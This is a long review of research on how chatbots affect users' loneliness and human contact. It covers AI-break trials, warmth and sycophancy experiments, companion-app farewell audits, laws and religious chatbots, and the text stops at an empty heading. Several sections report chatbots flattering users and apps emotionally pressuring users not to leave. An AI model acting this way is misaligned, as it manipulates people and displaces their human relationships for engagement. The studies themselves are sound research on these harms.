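Zhao and colleagues did ask about time with other people throughout their trial, and they chose at random who would give up AI. They posted the results in November 2026. Dora Zhao and Robert Kraut had both worked on the Stanford studies of Character.AI users. Zhao told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that nobody had settled how the more mundane uses of AI assistants affect people.

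The team screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users through Prolific, and 625 took part between May and July 2026. All used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. About 85% said they mostly used AI for productivity, and only 3.2% of their past chats were about relationships or personal reflection.

The team randomly assigned 306 participants to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to give them up for one day. It paid both groups at a rate of $40 a week, which came to $80 for the full two weeks and $5.71 for the single day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's list of ChatGPT conversations, which included messages sent from a phone. The extension could not detect the use of other assistants' phone apps, so the team relied on participants to report it. Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to the rules.

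The researchers hoped the one-day break would make the study's aim harder to guess and keep people from dropping out of one group faster than the other.

### Less lonely, but no happier

The table gives standardised effects of the two-week break, compared with the one-day break.

| Outcome | End of the two weeks | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | not asked |
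| Social support | +0.10 | not asked |
| Mood | no clear effect | +0.08, not significant |
| Well-being | no clear effect | +0.07, not significant |
| Time spent working | no clear effect | not asked |

People who gave up AI became slightly less lonely and met more people. The drop in loneliness was about the same size as the gain in well-being from giving up Facebook. Social support also rose, which is a little surprising because two weeks is hardly long enough to make a friend. Perhaps people remembered friends and relatives they could call on.

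The two groups worked about equally long. If AI saves people time, losing it might have kept them at their desks and away from their friends, but it didn't appear to do so. However, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows*, the researchers did not establish whether the amount or quality of work changed.

The evidence is stronger for the number of people met than for the hours spent with them. In daily surveys, the two-week group reported more contact and more time socialising, but the difference in average time socialising had a p-value of 0.077, which misses the usual threshold. Participants also seemed more satisfied with their interactions, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. A clear rise in people met and a doubtful rise in hours would make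 sense if the extra contact was brief. For example, someone who asks three colleagues a quick question each has talked to three more people but spent perhaps ten minutes doing it.

Even the main result is not very secure. The p-value for loneliness was 0.03, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.19. Zhao and colleagues had planned the trial to detect effects of 0.30 or more, and trials that only just detect an effect tend to overstate it. They had also registered a plan to compare the first survey with the last, but their main analysis included the surveys in between, which makes better use of the data. A check closer to the original plan gave a similar estimate.

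### Asking a person instead

The researchers think AI had been meeting practical needs that would otherwise have led people to talk to each other. Without it, some participants asked their families for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues.

But few participants described this. When the team asked people to write about any changes in their social lives, 42.3% of the answers described little or no change, and 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to people instead of AI. Others said they were less distracted or more present in conversation.

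Taken literally, these figures are hard to reconcile with the explanation. If only the 7.7% gained anything, each of them would have had to become about 1.3 standard deviations less lonely to produce an average effect of 0.10. That is a very large change to get from asking people for things like recipes. So either many more people asked others for help than mentioned it, or something else also reduced loneliness. The first is quite possible, since the question was open-ended and people soon forget a two-minute chat about a spreadsheet. But the remarks about distraction suggest that some people treated the fortnight as a general break from screens.

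The team also tested statistically whether changes in socialising and social satisfaction could explain the fall in loneliness, and found that they might. This adds little evidence, because the analysis was exploratory and people who feel less lonely for some other reason may also go out more and enjoy it more.

There is some independent evidence that AI discourages people from asking for help. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave 248 American office workers short descriptions of tasks, such as preparing a presentation due the same day. The worker in the description had used AI in some versions but not in others. Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback. The table shows how much lower these ratings were when the worker had used AI.

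| Task | Drop in willingness to seek help |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 0.41 |
| Checking a piece of work | 0.26 |
| Getting reassurance | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Looking up information | 0.12 (not significant) |

Looking things up is one of the main uses of ChatGPT, but in this trial it displaced colleagues the least. People were already reluctant to bother a colleague with a question they could answer themselves, so for facts an assistant may mostly replace a search engine. Assistants displace colleagues more in brainstorming, where a colleague used to be the obvious alternative.

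Privacy mattered even more than the task. Willingness to seek help was 0.31 points higher when the worker used AI in a shared workspace, where colleagues could see the exchange, than when the worker used it alone. Given the average drop of 0.24, this implies a drop of roughly 0.4 points with private AI and only 0.1 with visible AI. Participants said colleagues in the shared workspace would already know the background and could see that they had tried. But Chow and colleagues measured what people said they would do in an imaginary office, and recruited only people who used AI often and did not distrust it.

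In a Korean study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten frequent users, mostly students, keep a diary through four working days without AI. The participants found it embarrassing to ask people for help. One feared being taken for a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who asks others what he could easily look up. Some asked anyway, and two found people more helpful than the AI had been. Others struggled with Google, accepted worse work, or put the task off until the study was over.

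So removing an assistant does not turn every lost request into a conversation, but even a small share may be enough to matter. Someone who sends an assistant ten requests a day, and would otherwise have taken just one of them to a person, would have seven more conversations a week without it.

### Years of use, not minutes a day

Loneliness fell more among people who had held their ChatGPT accounts for longer, but it did not fall more among those who used it more each day. This fits poorly with the idea that AI displaces company by using up time, because the heaviest users should then have gained the most free time and company when they lost access.

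It makes more sense if the loss comes from habit. A programmer who spends four hours a day coding with ChatGPT may be a heavy user without having replaced anybody, since no friend would have helped for that long. Someone who has asked it two or three small questions a day since 2023 may have lost the habit of asking a flatmate or a brother anything, and so have more to regain by stopping. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the link with loneliness may change as assistants become a more established part of life.

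But people chose when to open their accounts. Early adopters may differ from later ones in their jobs, age or friendships, and one of those differences could explain why they benefited more from a break. The trial also excluded people who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day, which would make a difference between light and heavy users harder to detect. And because the average effect was so small, comparisons between subgroups are unreliable. The result about tenure is a good reason to run another trial, but perhaps too weak to support a conclusion on its own.

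### Expectation and dropout

Participants in any deactivation experiment may guess its purpose, and daily questions about how many people they had met made the purpose of this trial easier to guess. They might have reported more contact to please the researchers.

The null results on mood and well-being count somewhat against this, since people who expected a digital detox to do them good would presumably have reported improvements there too. Still, the questions about company were the ones that revealed what the study was testing. The team logged ChatGPT use by computer but relied on participants' own reports for everything about other people. Call records, or a short survey of the participants' friends, would have been a useful check on those reports. A third group, paid the same $80 to give up something else, such as online shopping, would have helped separate the effect of losing AI from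 the effect of any unusual fortnight.

Dropout is a more technical problem but may be more serious. By the end, 14.1% of the two-week group and 25.7% of the one-day group had left, a gap of 11.7 percentage points, probably because people in the one-day group had much less money to lose by quitting. The What Works Clearinghouse (2017), a US government programme that grades education research, calculated how large such a gap can be before it could bias a result by more than 0.05 standard deviations. With a fifth of the sample missing, the limit is 10 points on optimistic assumptions and 5.4 on cautious ones. The trial's gap exceeds both limits, and a bias of 0.05 would be half the size of its effect on loneliness.

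If dropouts differed from stayers in the same way in both groups, they would need to have been about 0.86 standard deviations less lonely than stayers at the end to explain the whole effect. That seems unlikely. If only the dropouts from the one-day group were unusual, a difference of 0.39 would be enough, which is easier to imagine because people with busy social lives may be the first to abandon a tedious survey that pays little. Similarly, in the year-long study of Character.AI users, those who came back had been less happy to begin with. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for people's earlier answers, so only differences that those answers failed to predict would still matter. A second method of correction gave similar results. Dropout probably did not create the effect, but it could have enlarged it.

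The result is also limited to people who would accept $40 to take a break from AI. Some who would refuse might depend on it for a living. Others might have nobody else to ask, and a break could do them real harm.

About four-fifths of the participants had used AI for something social. Personal chats were rare, but a single conversation about a failing marriage may displace more human contact than a hundred about formatting a report. The trial removed social and practical uses at once, so it cannot show that the practical requests were responsible for its results.

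A research grant from OpenAI helped pay the participants. The researchers say the company had no part in the design or analysis, and it is unlikely to have wanted these findings.

### After the two weeks, and beyond them

The estimated effect was larger at follow-up, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show that the benefit grew after people got their assistants back, and only about 70% of the original participants answered the later survey. The two-week group was also still using AI less, much as people who had left Facebook went on using it less afterwards. The fall in loneliness therefore lasted through two weeks of reduced use, but it may not last once use returns to normal. The follow-up left out the questions about social contact, so it cannot show whether people kept seeing more of each other.

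The trial might overstate how much company people would gain by giving up AI for good, because two weeks is short enough for them to rely on colleagues' help and postpone work. A colleague who enjoys being asked for ideas in the first week may be avoiding the requests by the tenth. Someone who puts off a difficult report until ChatGPT returns has more free time that evening but has to give up a later one to write it.

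The trial might also understate what everyone has lost, because the participants' friends and colleagues kept their assistants. *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025) reports interviews with 17 computing students at seven North American universities, who said they now took problems to AI instead of to classmates. Many felt isolated. When they did ask a classmate, the classmate often passed on an answer from AI or told them to ask it themselves. A participant in the deactivation trial could have met the same response. In a world without assistants, the classmate would have had to help or admit to being stuck too.

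### A French trial in the other direction

The deactivation trial is only weeks old, and nobody seems to have repeated it yet. The closest comparison is a French experiment that added AI conversations instead of removing them. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked people to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations made people lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and led them to eat more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, adds that they spent less time in person with friends and family.

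This trial has two advantages over earlier trials that gave people a chatbot. It had a comparison group with no assigned conversations, which the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked, and 12,365 participants, enough to detect effects of about 0.05 standard deviations. The trials of Replika and Sam could have detected only much larger effects, so their null results do not contradict this trial's findings. Dinners eaten alone are also a better measure than most because people can count them.

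Its weakness is the task, because anyone told to discuss personal matters every day for a month may start to dwell on them, whether with a chatbot or in a notebook. A control group that kept a diary would have shown how much of the harm came from the task rather than the chatbot. Louis Fréget himself suspects something similar. He told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and leave a person less inclined to go out or call somebody.

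In both trials, more AI use went with less company, and random assignment makes selection an unlikely explanation. Mood and well-being suffered in the French trial but did not improve when the Americans stopped using AI. The trials also tested different things, since Fréget and colleagues added the kind of personal conversations that made up about 3% of the Americans' chats. Their result therefore lends little support to the idea that using AI for recipes and brainstorming reduced the Americans' company.

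## How chatbot behaviour changes users' ties to other people

The French and American trials changed whether people used AI, or how much. Two other teams had people use a chatbot for about the same amount of time and varied how it behaved. One team varied how hard the chatbot tried to be the user's friend, and the other varied how readily it agreed with the user. If the harm comes partly from how a chatbot behaves, a company could reduce it without asking anyone to stop using the product.

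### A dial for friendliness

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials with 3,534 British adults. Most of the researchers worked at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

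Everyone talked to the same model, Llama 3.1, but the researchers turned its relationship-seeking behaviour up or down. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many stages before it produces each word. At one of the middle stages, the researchers added a fixed list of numbers called a *steering vector*:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

*h* stands for the model's own numbers at that stage, *v* for the steering vector, and λ for the dial setting. To find *v*, the team collected about 16,000 examples, each pairing a friendly reply with a distant reply to the same message. A computer then adjusted *v* until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely.

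In the trials, the researchers randomly assigned people to five chatbot settings, from −1 to +1. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at +1 it joked, expressed feelings and claimed experiences of its own.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. In simulations, requests such as "act more like a tool" shifted instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale, but shifted the strongly steered model by less than a quarter of a point.

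The table compares the two warm settings with the two cool ones in the main trial.

| Outcome | Warm compared with cool |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Helpfulness | no clear difference |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10 points |
| Sadness when the week's chats ended | +6 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +6 points |
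| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04, not significant |

The warm versions lost most of their appeal over the month. With each session, people found them slightly less engaging and the cool ones slightly more engaging. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of single conversations, where friendliness is most attractive, so they may be making chatbots friendlier than users would want after a month.

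Attachment did not fade in the same way. Sadness at the end of each week's chats rose in every group, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm chatbot instead of a cool one would add one person to this group.

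The evidence that people became attached is stronger than the evidence that attachment kept growing. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when the chats were about to end, so people may have understood the question about sadness differently. The difference between the warm and cool versions of the chatbot is more reliable, because the chats were ending for everyone.

At the end, the researchers also gave participants a chance to act on their attachment by telling them that the servers would shut down and offering a last conversation to say goodbye, for no extra pay. In the main trial 44% accepted, and people with a moderately warm chatbot accepted most often.

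Moderate warmth generally had the largest effects. Appeal, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a setting of +0.5, and the friendliest version seemed to put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour was increasing. The typical 2025 model scored about +0.3, so commercial chatbots were moving towards the setting that produced the most attachment.

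The chatbot's memory mattered much less than its warmth. Half the participants had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations. They clearly noticed the memory, but it did not make the chatbot more appealing or improve their health, and it made the chatbot seem only slightly more like a friend. Warm chatbots also gave people the impression of being remembered, even when the chatbots had no memory.

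### What the friendliness trials found about company

Kirk and colleagues' health questionnaires included the Lubben scale, which measures how many relatives and friends a person hears from at least once a month, could call on for help, and could talk to about private matters. They combined it with a loneliness scale into one score for social health, which did not differ significantly between the warm and cool versions. The margin of error for the difference ran from −0.02 to +0.10 standard deviations, so the warm versions can have harmed social health only slightly more than the cool ones, if at all.

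The result is precise, but the score could miss a good deal of displacement. A woman who goes from seeing her brother every week to seeing him once a fortnight still hears from him every month, so her answer to that question would not change. Everyone also had a chatbot, as in the MIT and OpenAI trial, so the comparison cannot show whether using any chatbot reduces people's contact with others. The people who had only one session offer a rough comparison, but the researchers did not assign people at random between the two trials.

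Half the participants discussed their feelings and personal lives with the chatbot, while the rest debated British policy. After a month, talking about personal matters had left people with slightly worse emotional health than debating policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, but the policy debaters were better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that people who had personal chats missed a benefit they could have had from other conversations. The French trial found more direct harm from personal conversations.

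### A chatbot that takes the user's side

A chatbot's friendliness is hard to separate from its tendency to agree with people. When Kirk and colleagues tested the model across a slightly wider range of warmth settings than the trials used, it gave sycophantic answers 37% of the time at the coolest setting and 89% at the warmest. Some of the effects of warmth may therefore have come from the chatbot agreeing with people more.

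Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, varied how much a chatbot agreed with users while keeping its instructions on tone the same. All versions used the same OpenAI model. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views and reasoning. For the neutral version, the model drafted a reply and a second step removed any language that validated the user. Most ordinary assistants affirm people to some extent, so these two versions probably differ more than a sycophantic chatbot and an ordinary one do.

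The team ran five studies with 3,075 Americans in early 2026. In the first, people said they wanted care and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical advice about equally from both. In the second, people who discussed a personal problem with one of the chatbots got more care and reassurance from the sycophantic version but did not find it more informative.

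In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice about a personal problem, discussed the problem with a chatbot, and then imagined raising it with that person. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make the person understand (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 standard deviations).

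The second result is close to what Horsfield called satisficing, since people who feel they have talked enough have less reason to ring a friend. But the researchers did not check whether anyone later had the conversation. Both effects were a little larger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners, perhaps because people have to ring a friend to share a problem that a partner may hear about over dinner anyway.

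### Three weeks of agreement

In the fourth study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The table compares the sycophantic version with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to close friends and family | +0.19 |
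| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03, not significant |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08, not significant |

People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. By the end, the sycophantic chatbot's users were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to a friend or relative. People assigned personal conversations with ChatGPT showed a similar shift in preference, but in this study the difference in the chatbot's manner caused part of the shift.

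Time with other people did not clearly change. Each group had roughly 340 people, so the trial could have missed a fall of up to about 0.18 standard deviations. The number of in-person interactions rose by that much when people gave up AI assistants for two weeks. The result makes a large fall unlikely, at least within three weeks.

The main article does not compare the chatbot groups with the group that had no chatbot on satisfaction or time with others. People in the no-chatbot group answered only the first and last surveys, while the researchers also asked about the study's main social outcomes during the three weeks. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it, perhaps by helping people see the other side of a quarrel. Both chatbots may also have reduced people's time with others.

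Ibrahim and colleagues think people became less satisfied because the chatbot raised their standard for being understood. People felt 0.56 points less understood by the neutral version than by other people, but only 0.13 points less understood by the sycophantic version. This difference statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers did not randomly assign how understood people felt by their friends. A bad week at home could have lowered both that feeling and their satisfaction.

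Alternatively, the chatbot may have turned people against whomever they had been complaining about. The team tested this in a separate experiment with 1,099 people and found that those who had one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more. Twelve such conversations might have a larger effect.

The topics probably made the effects larger than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone, because agreement could do the most harm there. But the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations and the study lasted only three weeks, which may have made the effects smaller. The effects on the main outcomes were no larger among people with weaker social networks, which is some evidence that isolated people are not the only ones at risk.

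Finally, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, for three exchanges each, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Offering a choice of personalities is therefore unlikely to protect many people. But these were first impressions, and Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot's appeal can be quite different after twenty sessions.

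### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps can also try to keep users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how often they do. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, they sent a goodbye and recorded the app's reply.

On five of the apps, 37% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.AI and 14% on Chai. In some replies the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon, and in others it offered a selfie or described grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which De Freitas advises, never did this. Each conversation started afresh, so the audit shows only how the apps respond to new users.

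The team then tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. People who got a plain farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 more messages. People whose chatbot said it wanted "to say one more thing" stayed for another 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages.

All five kinds of pressure kept people chatting longer. The best explanations were curiosity and, for some messages, anger; enjoyment did not explain it. Among those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely, including one who told the chatbot to take care of itself.

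The paper's summary reports that engagement rose by up to 14 times, but the comparison group did almost nothing after saying goodbye. An extra 82 seconds a day adds up to about eight hours a year, much of which might otherwise go to another app or to sleep. The experiments did not measure contact with other people. Pressure to stay could matter more if it makes users feel responsible for the chatbot, but a single 15-minute conversation is a poor test of that.

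In another experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using an app and to criticise it to others. HBS AI Institute's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) adds that curiosity has less effect when people see the message as manipulative. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid manipulative farewells, but it is stronger for some kinds than for others. Needy and coercive messages annoyed people most, while messages promising one more thing kept them chatting longest and drew few complaints. Companies that respond only to complaints might therefore drop the needy and coercive messages but keep the most effective kind.

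An app can also keep users engaged before they try to leave. People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their companions ended every turn with another question. One student's companion wished him a good day at school and asked to hear that night how it had gone. The student then had a chatbot to tell about his day before he had seen anyone that evening, although a friend could have said the same thing and an audit of farewells might well count the message as harmless.

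Researchers have begun to turn such observations into standards. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper about teenagers, recommends that a companion chatbot never express jealousy or distress when the user leaves. *INTIMA* (2025), a set of tests by Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, scores whether a chatbot suggests talking to a human, tries to prolong the conversation, or presents itself as better than human company. Such tests can show a company how its chatbot behaves, but not whether people who use a better-scoring chatbot see more of their friends.

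### Appearance and role

An app can make a companion more vivid with augmented reality, which shows it in the user's room through a phone camera. Petrova's (2026) article *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* describes a study of this by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria in *Psychology & Marketing*. The article's headline goes far beyond the evidence, because the researchers asked students in the experiments to imagine using a chatbot.

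In the first experiment, 167 students imagined feeling lonely and talking to a chatbot that was either emotionally intelligent or more robotic. Those who imagined the emotionally intelligent one expected to feel better but less connected to other people. In the second, 350 students imagined either a text chat or a companion in augmented reality. According to *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026), the augmented-reality group watched a video demonstration and pictured the chatbot sitting beside them. This strengthened both expectations.

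Both experiments show what students think such a companion would do to them, not how it affects their actual contact with other people. Students who have heard that chatbots isolate people would probably predict that. The researchers had also read online comments by Replika users, one of whom said there was hardly any time left for friends. This is a first-hand report of displacement, but it cannot show how common the problem is. When people actually used ChatGPT, Fang and colleagues found that giving it a voice had no significant effect, so a more vivid chatbot does not necessarily change people's social lives.

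The role a chatbot plays may matter too. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted about 8,200 accounts of people's interactions with AI companions from nearly 249,000 Reddit posts on the subject. They sorted the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, philosopher and coach, and looked for signs of addiction in what people wrote.

Disruption to a person's life, including their offline relationships and personal goals, was most common with chatbots in the role of coach (25%) or guardian (19%), although people valued coaches for practical help. Chatbots in the role of romantic partner were more often linked to managing moods (38%) and to strong attachment (15%).

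These are associations in posts that people chose to write. Someone whose life is already in disorder has good reason to look for a coach. A neglected goal also counts as disruption, even if the person sees friends as often as before. Still, the result is some reason not to assume that a useful chatbot is safer for relationships than a romantic one.

### Reminders and referrals

Lawmakers have mostly turned to reminders that a chatbot is not a person. In *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, Higley (2026) interviewed Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University, who has written a commentary on these reminders with Linnea Laestadius. Campos-Castillo and Laestadius found no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment. Several studies show that people who feel close to a chatbot already know it is not a person.

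The friendliness trials support this view. Participants became more attached to the warm versions, even though most still believed that AI was not conscious. But a month with a warm chatbot also moved people about five points out of 100 towards thinking that AI is conscious. So a reminder might correct some users' beliefs about AI consciousness, even if it did not make them less attached.

Campos-Castillo also warns that reminders could do harm. Knowing that no human is listening can encourage people to confide more, which may deepen their attachment, and it may distress someone who has nobody else. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the two researchers think reminders can be useful in some contexts if designers choose the wording and timing carefully. Their warnings rest on related research, since nobody seems to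 have run a trial that gave some users reminders and measured how much time they then spent with other people.

Gupta and her colleagues recommend that chatbots suggest talking to a friend after a long or intense conversation, which is more directly relevant to displacement. Religious broadcasters seldom made a similar suggestion to people who phoned them. The closest trial tested Flourish, but Cachia and colleagues did not report its effect on time spent with other people. In the students' written comments afterwards, 10% described social benefits, and more credited the chatbot (22%) than the activities it suggested (8%).

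A company with many users could test this fairly cheaply. It could recruit volunteers and, for a random half of them, have the assistant end emotional conversations by asking whom they might tell about the problem. With about 6,300 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between the groups in their contact with other people. The trial should also record distress, because a suggestion to talk to a friend may sound dismissive to someone who has no friends.

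### What the laws require

In New York, a companion chatbot must remind its users at least every three hours that it is not human and "is unable to feel human emotion". Higley describes California's law, Senate Bill 243, as similar but focused more narrowly on minors. Shi and colleagues add that the California law, signed in October 2025, requires a chatbot to disclose that it is AI when a reasonable person could be misled. The law also includes protections for vulnerable users.

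These requirements mainly address deception and acute harm. They might prevent some displacement if a reminder leads someone to stop chatting and go out, but a person who chats for ten minutes at a time will never reach the three-hour mark. In nearly all the trials that found effects on loneliness or on satisfaction with other people, participants used a chatbot for much less than three hours at a sitting.

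Shi and colleagues consider California's definition of a companion chatbot reasonably broad, but want it to include general-purpose assistants explicitly. Kirk and colleagues' survey supports that change. A third of the survey's British participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants, and only 5% had used a dedicated companion.

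The proposal would require companies to do much more than issue reminders. They would have to warn new users that emotional conversations may change whom they turn to for support, limit how much a chatbot remembers between such conversations, stop rewarding it for prolonging them, and publish independent audits of whether heavy use is associated with less human contact.

The case for limiting chatbot memory is weak so far. Kirk and colleagues found that memory made little difference over a month, and Ibrahim and colleagues found effects on satisfaction without any memory. A limit would also have drawbacks. A user might have to explain a bereavement again every night, and the chatbot might not know that someone had mentioned suicide the week before. Memory might still matter more over several years, which neither trial could test.

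Removing the reward for long conversations would address the farewell tactics more directly. It would do less to reduce sycophancy, because people also choose agreeable chatbots. A company that ignored time spent and trained its assistant only on users' ratings could still produce one that flatters them. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that developers will have to change the models, because giving users more options is unlikely to be enough.

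To tell users when a practical conversation has become emotional, the company would have to monitor conversations for that change, and its software would sometimes get it wrong. For example, it might show a notice about emotional support to someone who only wants help writing a eulogy.

The audits would face selection bias, because lonely people are more likely to seek company from a chatbot. Regulators would learn more by requiring companies to test chatbot changes on randomly chosen users and measure how much contact they have with other people, as well as how satisfied they are.

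Rules that covered general-purpose assistants but applied only to emotional conversations would also not affect most use of those assistants. The people who met others more after giving up AI had mostly used it for work and other practical tasks, so a notice about emotional support would not have appeared in most of their conversations.

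## Chatbots as religious advisers

People now ask chatbots the kind of question that viewers of *The 700 Club* used to phone in, such as how to pray after a death or whether God forgives adultery. Many use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which are trained on text of every kind. Nobody seems to have measured how often these assistants suggest talking to a priest, an imam or a rabbi. Other companies make products just for religious questions, and three of them have described their designs in enough detail to compare.

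In 2023, Matthew Harvey Sanders's company Longbeard launched Magisterium AI, a chatbot named after the Latin term for the Catholic Church's authority to teach. It draws its answers from a collection of more than 28,000 Church documents and cites the ones it used. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) reports that Longbeard claimed up to 100,000 monthly users. Its answers are not always right. According to Catholic News Service's *Catholic chat bot*, the chatbot answered "no" when asked whether a priest can bless people in a same-sex relationship, although the Vatican had recently let priests decide when such a blessing was appropriate.

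Bible Chat is much bigger, with 40 million users, about a million of them active each day, according to EY's *Laurențiu Bălașa and Marius Iordache*. Two Romanian entrepreneurs, Laurențiu Bălașa and Marius Iordache, founded it in 2023. The company describes its AI as "trained exclusively on the Bible", which can't be literally true because the Bible has under a million words, far too few to teach a model to discuss panic attacks in modern English. It also describes a system that looks up Bible passages and bases its answers on them, which is more believable. A council of pastors, priests and theologians reviews the AI's development.

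The app Text With Jesus lets people text AI versions of Jesus, Moses, Mary and other biblical figures. Catloaf Software, a Los Angeles developer, launched it in July 2023 and instructed ChatGPT to play each figure, according to Religion News Service's *New AI app lets users text with Jesus and other biblical figures* (2023). The app's developer, Stéphane Peter, told Fox Business that no pastors were directly involved (*Text With Jesus app draws thousands*).

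### Which products send people to church

*In Defense of Catholic AI* (Sanders, 2025) makes the strongest promise. It argues that ordinary chatbots keep people chatting, whereas Magisterium AI is an "off-ramp" that answers a question and then points the user to a parish, the sacraments or a spiritual director. The prayer app Hallow, which includes Magisterium AI, shows new users a full-screen notice saying they should take personal and pastoral matters to a priest, according to its *Magisterium AI FAQ*.

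The app-store description of Catloaf Software's *Text With Jesus* doesn't mention churches or clergy. It does offer "spiritual advisors tailored to your specific faith tradition", but these are also chatbots. A guide published under the app's name, *AI Bible study without replacing pastors*, tells readers to bring anything weighty to "prayer, church, or a trusted leader", but someone who just downloads the app may never see it.

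| | Magisterium AI | Bible Chat | Text With Jesus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Reference tool | "Spiritual companion" | Jesus and other biblical figures |
| Advice about church | Go to a parish, the sacraments, a spiritual director | AI can't replace church relationships | Take weighty matters to church or a trusted leader |
| Where that advice appears | Notice on first use in Hallow | Company article | Online guide |
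| What subscribers get | More than 90 questions a week | Unlimited conversations | All the figures |

Bible Chat puts its users in touch with other people, though not necessarily anyone nearby. In its "Live Prayer" feature, users share prayer requests and pray for one another, much as people did in the chat rooms that Helland studied. The app also has a daily plan and a calendar of holy days. Its store description includes an invitation to join the app's own community but no suggestion to find a local church.

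All three products sell subscriptions, which gives their makers some of the reasons to keep users that CBN had for keeping callers. The conflict of interest looks fairly weak for Magisterium AI, because it allows 90 free questions a week, or about 13 a day, and few people have that many questions about doctrine. It is stronger for an app that stores facts about the user and sends personal voice messages from its figures.

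These are the companies' own descriptions, and the chatbots may behave differently. A researcher could check with an audit like De Freitas's study of farewells. Posing as a recently widowed man with no church, the researcher could start 200 conversations with each chatbot and count those in which it suggests contacting a congregation. CBN's counsellors in Boston set a low standard for comparison, recording about three referrals per hundred calls.

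Some religious organisations have objected to chatbots that play a religious role. In 2024 the Catholic group Catholic Answers launched an AI priest called Father Justin, and removed the priestly title within two days, after a public backlash. *Electric Priest*, an article in The Lamp, praises the group for acting quickly and calls the chatbot an excellent reference tool. Biblica, a Bible publisher, forbids AI developers who license its texts to present a system as God, Jesus, a pastor or a spiritual adviser. Such rules address deception, but people could still take questions they would have asked a priest to a chatbot that never claims to be one.

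### Who trusts a chatbot with their faith

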